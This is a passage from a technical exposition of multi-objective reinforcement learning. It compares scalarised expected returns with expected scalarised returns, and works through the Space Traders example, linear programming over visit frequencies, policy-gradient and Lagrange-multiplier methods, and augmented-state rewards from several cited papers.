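- P(s), the average reward collected before reaching s
- E(s), the average return of the episodes that visit s

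From these it works out the average return of the episodes that miss s:

E(not s) = [E − p(s)E(s)] / [1 − p(s)]

It then estimates what each action would do to the average over all episodes, and applies the threshold to that estimate:

U(a) = p(s)[P(s) + Q(s, a)] + [1 − p(s)] E(not s)

Suppose the ship always takes the direct route to B. Then p(B) is 0.9, the ships that arrive have collected (0, −6), and lost ships have a return of (0, −1). U for the direct route home is 0.9 × (0.9, −13.9) + 0.1 × (0, −1) = (0.81, −12.61), the average return of DD. U for the indirect route home is (0.9, −14.5), the average return of DI. The agent can now detect that a second direct trip would break the 88% requirement.

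With a constant learning rate, MOSS found DI in 15 of 20 runs. The other five ended with IT or TI, which both fail 15% of the time. With a falling learning rate, it found DI in all 20.

Ding and colleagues then roughly swapped the travel times of the two legs and kept the chances of success the same. In this variant, called Space Traders ID, DI takes 18.7 time units on average and ID takes 15.5, so ID is the target. MOSS never found ID, and its final policies were the same as before. At a constant learning rate, 15 runs ended with DI and five with IT or TI, while at a falling rate 20 ended with DI.

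The older methods do better on this variant. With exact values, they would learn the following policies, shown next to what MOSS learned with a falling rate:

| Learner | Original times (target DI) | Swapped times (target ID) |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective Q-learning, original reward | ID | ID |
| Multi-objective Q-learning, redesigned reward | DI | ID |
| MOSS | DI | DI |

In both versions, Q-learning with the original reward takes its risk on the way home, and MOSS takes it on the way out. Only the redesigned reward leads to the faster order each time.

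Ding and colleagues blame exploration. MOSS collects its statistics from every training trip, including those where the agent tries an outward route it doesn't prefer. A ship that misses B never succeeds, so the success part of U is p(B) times the success rate of the route home. The direct route home clears the threshold only if p(B) is above 0.978. An agent that tried the three outward routes equally often would have a p(B) of about 0.917. Because MOSS counts visits from the first episode, early exploration keeps p(B) low for a long time.

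Exploration may not fully explain the failure, because a version that gathered the statistics separately, using only the agent's current policy, also failed. Suppose the agent has perfect statistics and currently flies DI. It rejects the direct route home because p(B) is 0.9, and since it goes home by the indirect route, the direct route out is the fastest acceptable one. Each choice is right given the other, so the agent has no reason to change either. The same is true of ID, in both versions of the task, so an agent that reaches the wrong one of these two policies can stay there.

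### Choosing a whole policy at the start

The agent that commits to one of the nine policies before each trip avoids this problem because it compares DI with ID directly. Ding and colleagues report that this agent found DI in 14 of 20 runs with a constant learning rate and in all 20 with a decreasing one. Noisy estimates account for the six failures.

The drawback is the number of policies, which is |A|^|S| for |A| actions and |S| states. Telling a success rate of 0.90 from the threshold of 0.88 takes about 900 trips if the designer wants the gap to be two standard errors. With three actions in each of ten states, testing all 59,049 policies this carefully would take about 53 million trips. Dropping bad policies early would reduce the number of trips, but the number of policies still triples with every extra state.

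A less wasteful version of the idea postpones the choice. Vamplew and colleagues describe algorithms that keep several value vectors for each state and discard only those that can't be part of a good policy. In Space Traders, such an algorithm would keep all three routes home at B, because none dominates another. Combining them with the three routes out gives nine vectors at A. Five of these are undominated, and the agent could pick DI from them.

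Two difficulties remain. When the ship arrives at B, the agent has to know which route home belongs to the policy it picked at A, and existing algorithms don't always record this when transitions involve chance. The number of vectors also differs from state to state, which doesn't suit ordinary neural networks. A planning algorithm by Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati also searches for such policies, but it needs the transition probabilities.

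### Letting the policy randomise

The search becomes much easier if the designer no longer requires a deterministic policy. For example, the earlier mixture of TI and II beats DI on both objectives, with an average return of (0.9025, −13.225). Since both policies take the indirect route home, the agent only has to randomise at A.

An even faster mixture meets the requirement. Finding it doesn't involve comparing policies one by one, because the designer can work with visit frequencies, the average number of times per episode that the agent takes each action in each state. Let x_I, x_D and x_T be the frequencies of the indirect, direct and teleport routes out, and y_I, y_D and y_T those of the routes home. Every ship leaves A once, and the ships that leave B are the ones that arrived there:

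x_I + x_D + x_T = 1

y_I + y_D + y_T = x_I + 0.9x_D + 0.85x_T

The averages that the designer cares about are weighted sums of these frequencies:

success = y_I + 0.9y_D + 0.85y_T

time = 12x_I + 5.5x_D + 10y_I + 7.9y_D

Minimising the time while keeping success at 0.88 or more is a linear program with six variables. The solution is x_T = 0.8, x_I = 0.2 and y_I = 0.88, with the other three at zero. The ship teleports out on 80% of trips, takes the indirect route out on the rest, and always comes home by the indirect route. It succeeds 88% of the time and takes 11.2 time units on average, compared with 14.5 for DI. (If success must be strictly above 88%, the agent needs slightly more indirect trips.)

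The same approach works for any concave utility, meaning one whose value at the average of two return vectors is at least the average of its values at each. Averaging two policies' frequencies gives the frequencies of some randomised policy, whose average return is halfway between theirs. Every local maximum of a concave utility over the set of frequencies is therefore a global maximum, so a method that keeps improving the utility can't get stuck at a worse one. To turn the best frequencies back into a policy, the designer divides each action's frequency in a state by the total for that state.

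The threshold utility that scores −∞ when the requirement fails counts as concave, since it is linear wherever the requirement holds and any mixture of two acceptable policies is acceptable. McMahan notes that, under a limit on an average, linear programming finds the best randomised policy in polynomial time. If the policy must be deterministic, mixtures are no longer available and the problem becomes NP-hard.

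Randomising isn't always acceptable. McMahan gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and points out that deterministic policies are easier to predict, implement and coordinate between several agents. In Space Traders, the company would send four ships in five on a plan with a 15% failure rate. A customer who learned that their ship had been assigned that plan might reasonably object, even though the company keeps its promise on average.

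Removing the randomness at the end does not work either, because an agent that always took the best mixture's most likely action would fly TI, which misses the requirement.

### Following the gradient of the utility

The linear program needs the transition probabilities, but policy-gradient methods can work from experience instead. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, that set the probability of each action. The learner runs some episodes, estimates which small change to θ would raise the score most, makes that change and repeats. Ding and colleagues recommend trying these methods next because they improve the policy as a whole and so avoid local decision-making.

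Under SER, the score is u(J), where J is the vector of average returns. By the chain rule, its gradient is

∇u(J) = Σ (∂u/∂J_m) ∇J_m,

where the sum runs over the objectives m. Each ∂u/∂J_m acts as a weight that says how much a little more of objective m is worth at the current averages. At every step, the learner therefore improves a weighted sum of the objectives, but it recalculates the weights as the policy changes. With u = log J₁ + log J₂, the weights are 1/J₁ and 1/J₂, so whichever objective is doing worse counts for more.

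The learner has to estimate those weights, and the obvious estimate has a bias that shrinks with more data but doesn't disappear. In the three-action problem from earlier, an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between (9, 1) and (1, 9) has a true average of 5 on the first objective, so the weight should be 1/5, or 0.2. If the learner estimates the average from one episode, it gets a weight of either 1/9 or 1, and the mean of those is about 0.56. With 100 episodes, the mean weight is about 0.201.

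Bai, Agarwal and Aggarwal (2021), in *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm*, use this biased estimate and prove that the learner still gets within ε of the best possible utility. This isn't obvious, because the problem isn't concave in θ even when u is concave. Their bound on the number of episodes grows with 1/ε⁴, so halving the permitted error multiplies it by 16. It also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁸, which is 10¹⁶ for a discount factor γ of 0.99. The bound is therefore more useful for showing how the number of episodes grows than for estimating how many a real task would take.

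Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the growth to about 1/ε², which is the best possible rate for ordinary reinforcement learning. Their method imitates a large batch of episodes at a small average cost:

1. Draw a level q, where level 1 has probability 1/2, level 2 has probability 1/4, and so on.
2. Run 2^q episodes. If that would exceed a set maximum, run just one and use its estimate of the weights.
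3. Otherwise, estimate the weights once from all the episodes and once from the first half of them.
4. Multiply the difference by 2^q and add it to the estimate from a single episode.

Multiplying by 2^q makes up for how rarely the high levels occur. On average, the differences add up to the gap between the one-episode estimate and the largest-batch estimate, so the result has only the small bias of the latter. With a maximum of 1,024 episodes, the method runs about ten episodes on average. Ganesh and Aggarwal also show that if the utility's second derivatives are well behaved, the main part of the bias cancels by itself and a standard policy-gradient method achieves the same rate.

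Both guarantees require the weights to change smoothly with the average returns, which rules out the threshold utility. Above the threshold, extra success has a weight of zero, and below it every policy scores −∞, so the gradient never moves the agent toward safer policies. The designer would have to replace the threshold with a smooth curve or treat it as a constraint. These methods also usually produce randomised policies, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge, so a designer who wants DI still needs a way to rule out mixtures.

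### Rewards that change with the policy

The standard way to handle a constraint uses an ordinary single-reward learner and adjusts its reward between rounds of training. In Space Traders, the reward is w for a successful delivery minus the time taken. The designer no longer has to choose w, which is called a Lagrange multiplier. After each round, the program updates it:

w ← w + η(0.88 − success rate)

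Here η sets the size of the change, and w is kept at or above zero. Success becomes more valuable when too many ships are lost and less valuable when more arrive than necessary.

When w is a little below 90, the best policy is TI, which succeeds 85% of the time, so w rises by 0.03η. Once w passes 90, the best policy is II, which always succeeds, so w falls by 0.12η. The learner therefore flies TI in about four rounds out of every five. Averaged over those rounds, it succeeds 88% of the time and takes 11.2 time units, the same as the solution of the linear program. But anyone who stops the training and keeps the latest policy gets either TI, which is too risky, or II, which is slower than necessary. DI never appears, because it isn't the best policy for any w.

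In the two-branch problem, where at least 60% of episodes must succeed, this adjustment also lets results on one branch affect the agent's choice on the other. If π₃ succeeds 75% of the time, w settles near 40, where the agent always chooses the low-cost π₂ on the rare branch. If π₃ succeeds only 60% of the time, w settles near 80, and the agent chooses the safe π₁ on one in five visits to that branch. The agent doesn't need to be told how well π₃ works, because a change in π₃'s success rate changes the overall success rate, which changes w.

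*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) extends this to any goal of minimising a convex function of the visit frequencies, which is the same as maximising a concave utility. The paper treats the problem as a game in which one player sets the reward, the other finds a good policy for it, and the first then changes the reward in response. Any algorithm that solves ordinary reinforcement learning problems can act as the second player. For the first player, the paper usually recommends setting the reward to the gradient of the utility at the average visit frequencies so far.

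In the three-action problem with the logarithmic utility, suppose the agent starts with the action that returns (9, 1). The weights are then 1/9 and 1, which make (9, 1) worth 2, the balanced action about 4.4 and (1, 9) about 9.1, so the agent chooses (1, 9) next. The average is now (5, 5) and the weights are equal. The two lopsided actions are worth 2 each and the balanced one 1.6, so the agent goes back to a lopsided action and keeps alternating. The average approaches (5, 5), the best possible under SER, although no policy the agent plays in a single round achieves that average.

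Zahavy and colleagues prove that if both players use suitable algorithms, the average of the policies approaches the optimum, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds. To use this average, the designer can pick one of the K policies at random before each episode, or convert the average frequencies into one randomised policy.

They also prove that a fixed reward can't replace the game in general, because some convex problems have only randomised solutions. One example is exploring an environment by visiting its states as evenly as possible. The "reward" in their title therefore has to keep changing. A designer can use this changing reward instead of one that encodes the answer, since the update rule needs only the utility and the learner's average results, but the designer has to accept a randomised policy.

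### An exact reward for ESR

Under ESR, the designer can do better and write a reward that works in every environment. Kim and colleagues give the agent an augmented state, which contains its running total R and the time step, and replace the reward vector r with

F(R + r) − F(R),

where F is the utility of an episode's total reward. Each step therefore pays the change in utility that it causes. If the totals after each step are R₁, R₂ and so on up to R_H, the new rewards add up to

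F(R₁) + [F(R₂) − F(R₁)] + … + [F(R_H) − F(R_{H−1})] = F(R_H).

The intermediate terms cancel, so the rewards sum to the utility of the episode. This holds even if F(0) isn't zero, because the first reward is defined as F(R₁). Maximising the average sum is therefore the same as maximising ESR, which any ordinary single-reward algorithm can do.

In the earlier example from Kim and colleagues, the agent has already received (2, 0) when it chooses among the three actions. The logarithm in their utility is undefined when a total is zero, so F here is the product of the two totals. Choosing (1, 9) raises the product from 0 to 27, so the agent receives a reward of 27. If another step then gave it (1, 1), the totals would go from (3, 9) to (4, 10) and the reward for that step would be 40 − 27 = 13. The two rewards would add up to 40, the final product.

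This reward is also a case of potential-based shaping. A simpler scheme gives the agent the whole utility at the end of the episode and nothing before. Shaping that scheme with the potential F(R), set to zero once the episode ends, produces the reward above. The ranking of policies stays the same, but the agent gets feedback at every step.

So there is a general method for ESR that works without knowing the transition probabilities or the policy it is meant to find. It enlarges the state space, because the agent has to learn what to do for every running total it might have. The method doesn't help with SER, because SER applies the utility to the average over episodes, so a single episode has no utility to divide among its steps.

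Kim and colleagues combine the two criteria in the objective G(E[F(R)]), which applies F to each episode's returns and G to the resulting averages. The objective reduces to ESR when G is linear and to SER when F is linear. Their algorithm, AETDICE, handles F with the transformed reward and G by optimising visit frequencies over the augmented states. It learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and penalises policies that stray far from them.

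In one experiment, a taxi has 50 steps to serve two groups of passengers whose routes lie far apart. The policy trained for ESR served both groups in every episode. It turned to the second group after three deliveries for the first. The policy trained for SER served only one group per episode and balanced the groups across episodes. Settings between the two criteria gave a mixture of these behaviours.

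In another test, a simulated robot earned reward for moving in either of two perpendicular directions. With equal linear weights, it moved diagonally. When F favoured extreme results and G favoured balance, it moved only in one direction in 67% of episodes and only in the other in 33%. A walking robot trained on the ratio of distance to energy often fell over when saving energy counted for too much. Adding a second utility for staying safe prevented this.

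The evidence for AETDICE is mixed. On the two-direction task with a linear G, a standard algorithm with the transformed reward scored 1,251, while AETDICE trained for the same objective scored 1,067. A weighted sum that counted only one direction scored 1,221, and its reported range overlaps with the best method's. The transformed reward seems more useful than the new algorithm when the designer wants only ESR. AETDICE is useful for the combined objectives, which the standard algorithm can't handle.

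Learning from recorded episodes also makes the larger state space harder to handle. The theory behind AETDICE assumes that the data cover every action in every reachable combination of state, running total and time step. A data set may contain many examples of a state but none in which the agent reached it with a particular total.

### Needing rewards after training

An agent with an augmented state must keep receiving rewards after training to update its running total, whereas an ordinary agent doesn't need them because its policy depends only on the environment's state. Vamplew and Foale point out that earlier work had overlooked this requirement, and that it applies to policy-gradient methods as much as to Q-learning.

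The rewards are usually still available in a video game or in online trading, but they may not be for a physical robot. Vamplew and Foale mention robots that learn to fold clothes or handle liquids using thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers to measure the reward during training. Installing these sensors wherever the robot works could cost too much, and if one failed, the robot would be unable to follow its policy even if it could still see. A robot trained in a simulator has a similar problem if its reward depended on quantities available only in the simulator.

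The proposed remedy is to train a model that predicts the reward for each transition. This is easier than learning a reward from human preferences, because the designer has recorded the true rewards during training and can use them as examples. For SER, the table of average rewards already provides these predictions. A randomised SER policy built from visit frequencies doesn't need the table, because it depends only on the environment's state.

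For ESR, the designer has to decide before training whether the agent will see real rewards afterwards. Vamplew and Foale extend their earlier two-step problem, in which the utility is the smaller of the two totals. In the first state, the agent can now choose between two actions:

- The risky action gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and the agent can then add (4, 0) or (0, 4).
- The safe action leads to a total of (3, 3).

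An agent that sees its real rewards should take the risky action and then even out the totals, for a utility of 4. If predicted averages replace the real rewards, the average utility falls to 2, as before. An agent trained on real rewards has also never encountered the resulting total of (2, 2). An agent trained with the predictions from the start would choose the safe action and get a utility of 3.

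Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training on the model's rewards if the real ones won't be available later. This works in their example but can mislead the agent in others. Suppose the risky action ended the episode and the safe one gave (1, 1). The model would predict (2, 2) for the risky action, so the agent would expect a utility of 2 and choose it, but the utility of every real episode would be 0. The designer can avoid this by using the model only for the running total that the agent sees, and scoring each training episode with the true rewards.
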